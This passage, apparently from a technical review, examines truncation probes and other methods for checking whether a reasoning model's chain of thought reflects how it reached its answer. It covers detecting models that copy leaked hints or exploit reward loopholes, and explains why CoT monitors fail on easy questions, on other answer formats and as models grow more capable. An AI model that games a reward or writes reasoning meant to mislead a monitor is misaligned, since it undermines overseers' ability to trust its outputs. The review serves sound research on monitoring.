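How easily a model notices the hint also matters. The tutor's note and the hint in the self-commitment experiment both labelled the answer as an answer, and a model needs no training to use either. In TRACE's maths experiments, the leaked answer looked like a problem ID. In an example from Wang and colleagues, with the ID in the prompt, the hacking model earned the reward from the start, while the non-hacking model earned it only once its reasoning had reached the answer.

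The ID was equally visible to both models, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. The early answers reflected something that one model had learned to do. This is the best evidence for hint-visible probing, and it suggests first testing the probe on a model that has never trained on the loophole. If that model also answers early when the hint is in view, the probe is detecting the hint. If it answers late, an early answer from the trained model is evidence of a learned shortcut. This still doesn't show that a particular response used the shortcut, since a trained model could use the ID when forced to answer but solve the problem properly when allowed to reason without interruption.

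Masking also requires the tester to know what to delete. TRACE's main attraction is that testers can use it without knowing what the loophole is, but they can't mask a loophole they haven't identified, so it has to stay in the prompt.

### Measuring both routes

A masked replay measures the prompt's contribution by removing the hint. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) change the hint in one place at a time and measure each effect. They describe a response as a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. Information can reach the answer through the reasoning (P → C → A) or directly from the prompt (P → A). The larger the share that comes directly from the prompt, the less the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

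They trained Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, on multiplication and division problems that came with the remark "A Stanford professor guessed" and a number. The number was correct 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. The model trained in the ordinary way increasingly followed wrong guesses, while its CoT seldom mentioned the guessed number.

To compare the two routes, Jia and colleagues altered the number in the prompt or in the CoT by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it with a random value. They measured how far each change moved the model's answer probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. Their score is

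(KL from changing the CoT − KL from changing the prompt) / (sum of the two).

The score runs from −1, when only the number in the prompt matters, to 1, when only the number in the CoT does. If changing the number in the CoT gave a divergence of 0.1 and changing it in the prompt gave 0.3, the score would be −0.5. The score became more negative over the course of ordinary training, whichever way the number was altered.

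This test leaves the CoT in place, so it can help show whether the hint in the prompt still affects the answer after the model has written its reasoning. A forced early answer can't show this because it cuts the CoT short. When the hint is correct, the test's result is ambiguous, because the model may have reached the same number on its own. Changing that number in the CoT would then disrupt reasoning that didn't rely on the hint.

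Changing the training method changed the score. In one version, which Jia and colleagues call CoT Gradient, only the CoT tokens directly shape the model's parameter updates. With this version, the score stayed near or above zero, and the CoT mentioned the professor's number much more often. This supports the idea that the score tracks a real change in how the model reaches its answer, though both measures come from the same experiment.

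Jia and colleagues also propose measures that don't require a known hint. One blocks the model's access to the prompt while it writes its answer and records how much the answer probabilities change. This resembles a masked replay but hides the whole prompt, including the question, so a CoT that leaves out an ordinary detail of the problem would also score badly. The measure was unreliable when the model gave one answer almost all the probability, which is common after training and nearly universal when a prompt contains a labelled hint. For this reason, they prefer gradient-based measures, which require access to the model's weights. The score for the two routes also uses KL divergence, as this measure does, so it may be unreliable in the same cases.

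Information in a prompt can also affect an answer that the model can't give before reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) examines difficult medical diagnoses in which the prompt included details such as the patient's sex. In the cases studied, the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a CoT, even with the detail in the prompt. Forcing an answer before any reasoning would have revealed nothing suspicious.

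They then compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without the detail, this time letting it reason. If it was correct in 50% of runs with the detail and 40% without it, at least a fifth of the correct answers with the detail would depend on it, since (50 − 40)/50 = 0.2. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses and one clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but almost none of the CoTs included a statement of this influence.

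Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need its CoT for one part of a task and not for another. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values step by step but then account for the patient's age in a single step without writing about it. The team forced answers only before the reasoning began, so a full curve, with answers forced throughout the reasoning, might still have risen early in some of these cases. But if a detail such as age takes effect near the end, the curve will rise late, as it does in honest work, even though the detail was in the prompt from the start.

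## Why do honest prompts also produce early answers?

A model can answer early even when the prompt doesn't leak the answer. Suppose a prompt with no hint asks how many apples Mia picks in total if she picks 3, then 4, then 5. Most models can reply 12 before writing any reasoning, and a truncation probe would give that response the same score as one copied from a hint.

An early answer on an honest prompt is a false alarm if the auditor is looking for shortcuts, because the model took none. But the score is accurate as a measure of temporal faithfulness, because the model wrote reasoning it did not need.

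The table shows four invented runs on Mia's problem, all without a hint and ending on 12. It uses the same cuts and areas as before, with a maximum of 0.90.

| Run | Forced answers at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the sum | 3, 7, 7, 12, 12 | 0.375 |
| Can give the total at once | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0.90 |
| Works out the sum, then rechecks it at length | 7, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0.825 |
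| Writes the total first, then explains it | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0.90 |

The verifier-based and reward-free probes give identical areas because every run ends on the correct answer. The last three runs look suspicious on both probes.

The third run can contain the same working as the first. Suppose the first is 60 tokens long and the answer becomes available at token 45, or 75% of the way through. If the model adds 120 tokens of rechecking, token 45 is only 25% of the way through. If a model needs n tokens to reach its answer and then writes m more, its commitment latency is n/(n + m), so extra text lowers the latency even though the model needed just as much reasoning.

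### Questions the model can answer at once

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared easy and hard questions on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The easy questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and the hard ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

They tried to predict each model's final answer from successive prefixes of its CoT in three ways: forcing the model to answer, training a classifier on its activations, and asking a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) which answer the text so far pointed to. The monitor could decline if the text didn't favor any answer. The target was always the model's own answer, so forced answering is a reward-free probe here.

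On MMLU, forced answers and the classifier were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On GPQA, all three started lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly forced answers and the monitor gained accuracy as the CoT went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.334 and 0.185, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

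One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The classifier gave option B a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the classifier's prediction didn't change. On a question about Python, by contrast, the model first favored the answer for Python 2. At step 38 it noted that the question was about Python 3 and changed its answer, and the classifier's prediction changed at the same time.

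The first pattern was common. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1 (41%) and 124 of 514 from gpt-oss-120b (24%), the classifier's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or more and never fell below that. A probe for early commitment would probably flag most of these responses, although none of the prompts contained a hint.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". That label fits the mismatch between the text and the model's confidence, but part of the gap is unavoidable because the monitor has no text to read at the start and has to decline to answer. Any question that a model can answer from memory will therefore produce a gap.

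Their evidence on backtracking is also weaker than their abstract suggests. They write there that backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. But in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, there were 0.020 such moments per step when the classifier was confident throughout and 0.045 otherwise. This roughly twofold difference is too small to clear an individual response of suspicion.

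### Answers that exist before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the model's answer in its activations at the last token before the CoT begins. They tested five small instruction-tuned models on four yes-or-no tasks. For each model and task, they averaged these activations over questions the model ended up answering "yes", subtracted the average for "no", and used the resulting direction to predict the model's answers to new questions.

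These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, the model in the two hint experiments on GSM8K:

| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | AUROC before the CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.8% | 78.8% | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | 88.0% | 86.6% | 0.998 |
| Judging statements about sport | 69.8% | 81.0% | 0.903 |
| Logical deduction | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 |

On tasks where the CoT made little difference to accuracy, the final answer was almost perfectly predictable before the model started writing the CoT. The answer was much less predictable on logical deduction, where the CoT helped. We would expect this if early answers on honest prompts come mainly from questions that don't require written reasoning.

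To test whether the direction affected the answer, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations along it while the model wrote. This changed the answer more often than pushing equally hard in a random direction. In one case, the model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the push may have changed the final answer directly, because it continued while the model wrote that answer.

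An answer the model has before it writes its CoT can still change. Replacing the CoT with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed between 52% and 78% of answers on anachronisms, the task where the CoT had contributed least to accuracy. A high score at the first cut therefore doesn't show that later reasoning would have no effect on the answer.

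The findings may apply less to models trained for long reasoning. On gpt-oss-20b, the answer was harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect.

Some early answers may come from memory. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this on 250 problems from GSM8K and their translations into ten languages. They changed one number in each problem that a model could solve without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still gave the original answer to 32% of the edited English problems, and to 20% when it could reason first. These figures overstate memorisation, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. Still, a probe tested only on a well-known benchmark could count a remembered answer as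 a leaked one.

A question can also look easy and mislead the model. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that the car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo did not force early answers, but a separate model trained to interpret activations decoded "walk" just before the recommendation in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. If forced answers showed the same early commitment, only a reward-free probe would flag these responses.

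### Writing on after the answer is settled

Easy questions and long-windedness often occur together, because a model that can answer at once may still write several paragraphs. The study by Scalena and colleagues separates the two by excluding every response where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. In the remaining responses, the point of commitment was still, on average, closer to the middle of the CoT than to the end.

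The test of corrupted numbers suggests that text after the point of commitment affected the answer less than earlier text did, but still had some effect. With 20% of the numbers changed, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before that point and in 95% if they came after it. With 50% changed, those rates fell to 27% and 72%.

Stopping the model early is a more practical test. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once their classifier was 95% confident, which saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA, an 80% cut-off saved 50% of the tokens and kept the same share of performance. So even on hard questions, much of the text came after the classifier could predict a good answer.

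The two studies disagree about what drives early answers. Boppana and colleagues emphasise question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more. The choice of responses probably explains part of the disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues removed questions that needed no reasoning, where difficulty should have its largest effect.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. The researchers converted each model's activations at each step into token probabilities to estimate when it had formed the correct answer. They counted the model as committed when the probability of the correct answer's token exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the written text had stated that answer yet. The model's internal commitment and its written text agreed on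 61.9% of steps on average.

They then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping categories. The largest category, "confabulated steps", contained 58.0% of the mismatches. In these steps, the model kept writing while the signal barely moved. Cutting the CoT at one of these steps gave 7.8 percentage points higher accuracy than cutting the same response at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. Both results suggest the text contributed little to the answer.

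The 61.9% figure does not measure how often models answer early, because a mismatch can also occur when the text mentions the correct answer before the signal rises, for example while the model is listing the options. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, agreement was almost uncorrelated with a separate measure of early commitment (0.05). Like a verifier-based probe, the method needs a reference answer and treats a model that has settled on a wrong answer as undecided.

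One result from Li, Yang and colleagues complicates the link with easy questions. The signal and the text tended to agree less where the CoT improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42), though much of this came from ProsQA, a planning benchmark, and the rank correlation was not significant. The result is a reason to be careful about inferring that a CoT was useless just because it continued after the answer had formed.

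Reporting the number of tokens before commitment as well as the fraction is a simple remedy for false alarms caused by long-windedness. A model that needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem and then writes 9,000 more has a latency of 0.1, which looks early. The typical hinted run in Shen and colleagues' experiment committed after about ten tokens. The token count would distinguish these two cases, but not copying a hint from answering an easy question.

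### Answers already written in the prefix

A forced answer is also uninformative if the kept text already states it. Someone who reads "so each person gets 6 cookies" and is asked for the answer will say 6, whatever the rest of the text contains.

Liu and colleagues designed a score that discounts these cases. At each cut r, they measured a(r), the share of problems with a correct forced answer, and g(r), the share of those problems where the correct answer already appears in the kept text. Their latent reasoning score is

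the integral of a(r) × (1 − g(r)) from r = 0 to r = 1.

If a model answers 80% of problems correctly at some cut and has already written the answer in a quarter of those correct cases, that cut contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 instead of 0.8.

The adjustment made a large difference in a comparison of three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. These are the English results. The first area is the ordinary verifier-based area, and AIME is the harder benchmark.

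| Model | GSM8K problems, ordinary area | GSM8K problems, adjusted | AIME, ordinary area | AIME, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Nemotron, trained to reason | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

Nemotron has the highest ordinary area on the easier problems but the lowest adjusted score. It often wrote the correct answer within the first 20% of its steps and then kept checking it, so most of its early forced answers could have come from reading its own text. On AIME, all three models have adjusted scores near zero, which suggests that they rarely had the answer to a hard problem before writing it down.

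A reward-free version would check for the model's own final answer instead of the correct one. Both versions miss the shortcut if a model copies a leaked answer into its first sentence, because the score discounts everything that follows. A person or a monitor reading the text might still notice an answer with no working before it.

The score also relies on matching strings, so a number from an intermediate step can be mistaken for the final answer. Liu and colleagues think this had a limited effect on their results, because many of the answers have several digits. It would matter more for multiple-choice questions, where a model often lists every option before choosing one.

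### Stronger models answer earlier

Early answers are therefore partly a measure of ability. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović raised this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). They took one of Lanham and colleagues' tests, which measures how often a model gives the same answer with and without a CoT, and ran it on other model families. After they corrected for models' preferences for particular answer options, the measure was strongly correlated with accuracy, so a model could look less faithful simply because it was better at the task.

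The same pattern appears throughout the CoT. Boppana and colleagues trained their classifier on DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models distilled from it. They measured how often the classifier predicted the model's final MMLU answer, averaged over all positions in the CoT.

| Model size | Average accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55% |
| 7 billion | 64% |
| 14 billion | 72% |
| 32 billion | 73% |
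| 671 billion | 88% |

This average is close to the area under a self-commitment curve, but it uses the classifier's predictions instead of forced answers. An auditor who set a limit of 0.75 after testing the four smaller models would find that the largest model exceeds it on ordinary questions. The exact values depend on how well each classifier trained, and training was unstable for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Forced answers from the smaller models were also less reliable than the classifier. Even so, the overall trend is hard to explain without differences in the models' ability.

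Verifier-based areas also rise with model size. In Liu and colleagues' study, the English area on the GSM8K problems was 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, 0.59 at 14 billion and 0.75 at 32 billion. Part of this increase reflects the larger models' higher final accuracy.

A model's ability can also vary by language. The 32-billion-parameter model had an area of 0.75 on the English problems but only 0.38 on the same problems in Swahili. A threshold set on Swahili prompts would flag many honest English responses, and one set on English prompts would miss shortcuts in Swahili.

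The models in these studies are much less capable than the current flagships, which can presumably answer more questions without written reasoning. A fixed threshold, such as TRACE's, therefore becomes outdated as models improve.

### Choosing a fair baseline

The most direct remedy is to run each problem with and without the suspected hint and compare the two curves. This holds the problem and the model constant, so neither difficulty nor ability can explain a difference. It requires a clean version of the prompt, and it fails when the clean curve is already at its maximum. In the tutor experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer at the 10% cut on 113 of 1,000 problems without seeing the key, so the key could not have improved the first forced answer on those problems. A stronger model would answer more problems correctly at that cut, leaving fewer on which the key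 could improve the first answer.

Another option is to force an answer before any reasoning and measure how much the CoT adds. Scalena and colleagues did this for each response. If p₀ is the model's confidence with no CoT, pₙ its confidence with the full CoT and pᵢ its confidence at a given cut, the adjusted value is

(pᵢ − p₀) / (pₙ − p₀).

Adjusted confidence is 0 when the model is no more confident than it was at the start (p₀) and 1 when it has reached its final level (pₙ). The adjustment is unreliable on easy questions. If p₀ is 0.95 and pₙ is 0.98, a random change of 0.02 counts as two-thirds of the total increase. Scalena and colleagues avoided this by discarding responses where p₀ and pₙ differed by less than 0.5.

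Subtracting p₀, the model's confidence before reasoning, creates a more serious problem for an auditor looking for leaked answers. A hint in the prompt raises p₀ just as an easy question does, so the subtraction removes the evidence of copying along with the false alarm. The auditor has to take the baseline from the same prompt without the hint. If confidence before reasoning is 0.10 without the hint and 0.95 with it, the hint accounts for the difference.

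When paired prompts are not available, an auditor can group problems by difficulty and set a threshold for each group. Difficulty should be measured for the model under test, since the same MMLU questions required far more reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model than from DeepSeek-R1. The auditor can, for example, use how often the model solves a clean version of each problem without a CoT. Small groups make the thresholds unreliable. In a group of 50 honest responses, a threshold that flags the most extreme 5% depends on two or three of them.

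Recalibrating after training accounts for the model's gain in ability, but whether it is safe depends on where the loophole is. If some of the prompts leak the answer, the auditor can set the new threshold by running the trained model on prompts without a leak. But if the reward is faulty, the model can exploit it on every prompt. A model that has learned to give negative numbers will also give them on the calibration problems, and the new threshold will end up too high to flag the hack.

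A safer reference in that case is a second model trained on the same kind of task with a reward that the developer trusts. Wang and colleagues trained clean models like this for their experiments. For a large model, this could mean paying for a second training run, and a developer who had a fully trustworthy reward would probably have used it to train the original model.

### How a token limit can distort the comparison

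A setting that seems unrelated to faithfulness can also make a baseline wrong. Jo first ran the car-wash question with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. With thinking on, the model gave the wrong recommendation in 45% to 95% of responses, depending on the system prompt, so thinking appeared to help.

Jo then read the responses that contained no recommendation. Of the 35 in thinking mode, 31 had run out of tokens partway through the reasoning. The analysis had counted these as free of the error. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every response finished, and the rate of wrong recommendations in thinking mode was 85% to 100%, about the same as without thinking. The experiment covers one question and one model, but it would be easy to miscount unfinished responses in the same way elsewhere.

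The same problem affects truncation probes in two ways. A response that stops at the token limit has no final answer for a reward-free probe to match, and it will usually fail a verifier. If the tester discards these responses, the remaining ones are mostly short, and the baseline will reflect the problems the model found easiest. If the tester instead forces a final answer at the limit, the CoT lacks any rechecking that would have followed, so the model appears to commit later, as a fraction of the text, than it would in a complete response. A threshold set under one token limit may therefore not suit responses generated under another.

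## How do the results depend on the type of task?

Much of the evidence for both probes comes from grade-school word problems, which suit truncation unusually well. Their answers are short whole numbers that are easy to compare and hard to guess, and the model has to compute the intermediate quantities in order. In the problem about Beth's cookies, for example, it computes 8 dozen, then 96, then 6. The curve for honest reasoning therefore tends to stay low until late in the reasoning, so a leaked answer can raise it a lot.

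### How late the answers arrive on word problems

The tutor experiment by Shen, Shang and colleagues shows how far into its explanation a 3-billion-parameter model first answers correctly on ordinary prompts. Given only the question, Qwen2.5-3B explained 1,000 GSM8K problems. The experiment cut each explanation at five points and forced the model to give one answer at each. The table counts the problems by the first cut at which the forced answer was correct.

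| First correct at | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 113 | 51 | 113 | 345 | 211 | 167 |

The model gave the correct answer at one or more cuts of the explanation on 833 problems. On 556 of these (67%), it first did so after the halfway point. The early correct answers seem to come mostly from questions that need no written reasoning, since the model got 116 problems right with no explanation, about as many as with the first tenth of the explanation.

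When forced to answer after the full explanation, the model was correct on 784 problems. On another 49, it answered correctly when the explanation was cut off earlier but wrongly at the end. Some of the early correct answers were probably luck, because an intermediate quantity can happen to equal the final answer.

This distribution may not hold for current models. The larger reasoning models in Liu and colleagues' study answered GSM8K problems much earlier. Lorup found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model from 2026, solved 98.1% of a sample from MATH, a harder benchmark of competition-style problems. Such a model can presumably solve nearly all of GSM8K and, if so, would often answer early without a hint. Nobody seems to have published the same distribution for a current flagship model.

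Memorisation could also produce early answers. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) cites GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that regenerates GSM8K problems from templates, where models' accuracy drops when the values change. The drop is consistent with partial memorisation, though it could have other causes. Keeping test problems out of the training data takes some care. Lorup, who trained a more concise version of Qwen3.5-9B partly on GSM8K's training set, removed 465 problems from other benchmarks' test sets because they overlapped with the training data, many of them as near-copies.

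### When the answer forms inside the model

A model that gives a late forced answer might already have had the answer but been unable to state it when interrupted. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer in the model's activations instead. They used short strings of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, in which every value is a single digit.

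For each variable, they trained a separate linear classifier at every token and layer to predict its value. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no sums in common. They counted the first token where a classifier was more than 90% accurate as the point by which the model had computed the value.

Before Qwen2.5-7B began its CoT, the best classifiers were 50.5% accurate for B, which takes one addition to compute, and 17.9% accurate for A, which takes two. Both reached 100% during the CoT. Accuracy for B passed 90% in the equation where the model wrote B's value, while accuracy for A passed 90% only in the last equation. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, followed the same order.

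Kudo and colleagues then copied activations from one problem into another. When they replaced activations in the CoT, the model often switched to the other problem's answer. Replacing activations in the question had little effect on the final answer. This is direct evidence that the written steps contributed to the answer, and forced answers alone cannot provide such evidence.

Accuracy before the CoT depended heavily on the number of steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 36% to 51% across the five difficulty levels for values that took one step, and 17% to 23% for values that took two or three. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, so we would expect late answers from models of this kind.

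The experiment's task was almost ideal for truncation. Every problem at a given level had the same structure, the prompt included three worked examples, and the models answered nearly every problem correctly. Kudo and colleagues limit their conclusion to this controlled setting and note that tasks too simple to need a CoT may behave differently.

### Testing the steps as a program

Even on word problems, the timing of an answer doesn't show whether the model had the right plan. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, instead calculated 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82.

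Suppose a tester cut this reasoning after each step and forced an answer. The answers would probably reach 82 only near the end, so a reward-free probe would show ordinary late commitment. A verifier would score every answer of 82 as zero. Neither result would suggest a shortcut, and the model didn't take one. Checking the arithmetic would also reveal no errors, because all four equations are true.

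Hegde tests the plan by turning the steps into a small program. Each number becomes the quantity it came from, which here gives

(eggs × eaten − eaten − baked) × price.

The tester changes one quantity in the question, runs the program to predict the new answer, and asks the model the altered question. With a price of $5, the program predicted 205, but the model answered 450. The mismatch is evidence that the model does not consistently follow the procedure in its written steps. The test needs no known correct answer and no judge, and usually takes only one extra response from the model.

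A suitable alteration existed for 937 of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, and for 847 of these, Hegde's software could also read an answer in the model's original response. In this group, the test refuted 297 (81.4%) of the 365 responses where the model had chosen a wrong plan or misread the question. A detector that only checked whether the reasoning was internally consistent flagged a smaller share of wrong-plan responses (12%) than of correct ones (18.3%).

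The test also refuted 45.5% of correct responses. The model answered only 28.6% of the altered questions correctly, so a mismatch often came from a new mistake instead of a fault in the original steps. Passing the test was more informative, since 60.6% of the responses that passed were correct, compared with 31.6% of the whole group. Hegde expects fewer false refutations from a stronger model but did not test one.

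Hegde's test catches errors that truncation misses because it checks what the steps predict, while truncation measures only when an answer becomes available. Two plans of the same length can produce the same truncation curve even if one is wrong. But the test can't catch a misunderstanding that the model repeats on the altered question, since the program will predict the model's new answer correctly. The test missed 40 of 180 wrong-plan responses.

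The same test might show whether a model copied a hint. If the number of people in Beth's problem changes from 16 to 8 but the prompt still says "Hint: the answer is 6", following the written steps gives 12, while a model that copies the hint will answer 6. Hegde did not include hinted prompts.

### The same measurement on four answer formats

Results vary widely across answer formats other than word problems. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer before the reasoning and after every sentence of it, then counted the responses in which the forced answer never changed.

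| Answer format | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Choice of tool | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

None of these prompts contained a planted hint. If the forced answers never change, the self-commitment curve is at its maximum from the start, so a reward-free probe would give these responses its most suspicious score. A threshold set on one format wouldn't work on another.

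Datta and colleagues' main result is that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, but that average depends heavily on how many queries came from each format.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the questions also differ in subject and difficulty. The numeric problems come from GSM8K, a maths dataset, and the multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects. Datta and colleagues also kept only numeric problems whose answer is a single token. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so this would leave them only one-digit answers, which are much easier to guess than most GSM8K answers. A cleaner comparison would give a model the same questions with and without the options.

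### Multiple choice and the effect of guessing

The verifier for a multiple-choice question is the answer key, and two answers match if they are the same option. Both checks are trivial, but guessing keeps both curves above zero.

Suppose a model guesses evenly among four options until its reasoning settles the question. Each forced answer before that point has a 25% chance of matching the correct option and a 25% chance of matching the model's own final one. Let A be the area a run would get if guesses never matched, with the same five cuts as before and a maximum of 0.90. With four options, the expected area becomes

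A + 0.25 × (0.90 − A) = 0.225 + 0.75A.

The honest run on the question about Mia's apples scored 0.375. On a four-option question, an honest run with the same timing would average 0.506, while a copied answer would still score 0.90. The gap between the honest and copied scores would therefore shrink by a quarter, from 0.525 to 0.394.

Guessing affects single responses more than averages. With one forced answer per cut, a guessing model has a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of matching at least once in three cuts, so the first match is weak evidence of when the model settled. Sampling five answers per cut and requiring four matches is much safer. A guessing model would pass that threshold only 1.6% of the time at any one cut, though its chance of passing at least once across ten cuts is about 15%.

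Models may favor some options when they guess, which makes individual scores harder to interpret. A model that picks C whenever it is unsure would score the full 0.90 on every question where it ends on C. Subtracting the floor would correct the average across a balanced set of questions, but not these individual scores. A tester could generate new responses with the options in a different order and check whether the early answer follows the letter or the content.

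Reading the model's probabilities also helps, because the most likely answer alone doesn't show whether the model is guessing. Boppana and colleagues ended the reasoning by opening an answer field and recorded the model's scores for the four answer letters. A probability of 0.28 for C suggests a guess, while 0.95 suggests a commitment.

Wang and colleagues noticed that models relied less on their CoT when trained on multiple-choice questions or Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the solver works out who is lying. They suspect that the models learned to guess from the available answers. TRACE reached an F1 of only about 0.6 when guessing was the hack, as in the AR-LSAT re-test.

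Difficulty still matters within the format, as the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond showed, but a model can settle on an answer early even when the question is hard. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Datta and colleagues measured 5.2% accuracy, yet the forced answer never changed in 39.2% of responses. At least 34% of responses therefore kept the same wrong answer throughout, and the two probes would disagree about all of these.

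### Competition mathematics

Guessing is less of a concern on hard maths problems, because the answer is often a large number or an expression. But the answer is harder to check, because both probes need a way to test whether two expressions written differently are equal.

Lorup's standard forms for answers help with this. Lorup also treats any two correct answers as the same, so the measure needs a reference answer even though its target is the model's own final answer.

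Lorup forced an answer from Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens and found the point after which the answer stayed the same. On a set of hard problems, half of the responses reached that point within the first 35% of their length. This figure doesn't isolate competition maths, because the set combines 279 competition problems with 397 hard MATH problems and 600 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing can help.

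The model also ran out of tokens on 124 of the 279 competition problems. Its final answer on those problems was itself forced, so it might have changed with a larger token budget.

Agreement between early answers was a poor sign of commitment on the hard set. Stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed reduced accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 on an easier mixed set. The model often kept the same answer for thousands of tokens before switching to a better one. The stricter version of commitment latency, which requires that the answer not change afterwards, is therefore the better measure here.

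Datta and colleagues also tested AIME 2026 and found that the answer never changed in 27.2% of responses. That would be striking for such difficult problems, but the sample was probably very small. That figure and the reported accuracy of 72.7% are both almost exact multiples of one eleventh, which suggests 11 or 22 problems.

Another complication is that when an answer is not a number, the model may not reach it in the CoT. *OS-Pruner* (2026), a study of how to shorten reasoning, found many non-numerical answers in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reviewed how to multiply polynomials in its CoT but did not reach the product there. Models like this one often finish the working in the answer section.

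This can mislead a truncation probe in either direction. If the tester lets the model write freely after the cut, the model may do the missing reasoning then, and the answer will seem to have been available early. If the tester demands only the answer, the model may fail even with its entire CoT in context. In the same study, gpt-oss-20b reliably gave only a final answer when told to, so differences between models' curves could partly reflect how well each model follows instructions.

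### Code

The usual verifier for code is a set of tests. Deciding whether two programs are the same is much harder than running tests, as the comparison of the two probes showed.

The tester also has to allow enough tokens for a complete program. Shen, Shang and colleagues limited forced answers to eight tokens, which is enough for an integer but would cut off almost any program. A program without its last line may not run, in which case it would fail every test and score the same as no program, even if the model had nearly finished a correct one.

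Partial credit creates a floor like the one in multiple choice. Wang and colleagues scored each forced program by the share of tests it passed, although their training reward required it to pass them all. A program that passed five tests out of ten would score 0.5 at that cut on the TRACE curve but would have earned no reward in training. On a problem with yes-or-no outputs, a program that always prints "YES" could pass about half of the tests. Scoring only complete passes would remove this floor, but with one program per cut it would also make each point on the curve either 0 or 1.

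These difficulties probably contribute to both probes' weaker results on code.

### Tool use

In tool-use tasks, a model may have to choose a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, and supply its inputs. The verifier can compare the tool's name and inputs with a reference call. If the model only has to choose a tool, checking whether two answers match is as easy as in multiple choice.

Choosing a tool is often too easy a task for a truncation probe to be useful. In Datta and colleagues' tests, the models picked one tool from a list of tools that took no inputs. In 97.7% of responses, Qwen3-4B chose the same tool wherever its reasoning was cut off. If honest responses already have a flat curve at the maximum, a leaked choice can't raise it.

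Search queries are more varied, and no single wording is correct. Datta and colleagues compared queries by turning each into a vector and measuring cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They counted two queries as the same if their similarity was at least 0.9, and did not run the searches to see whether the results matched.

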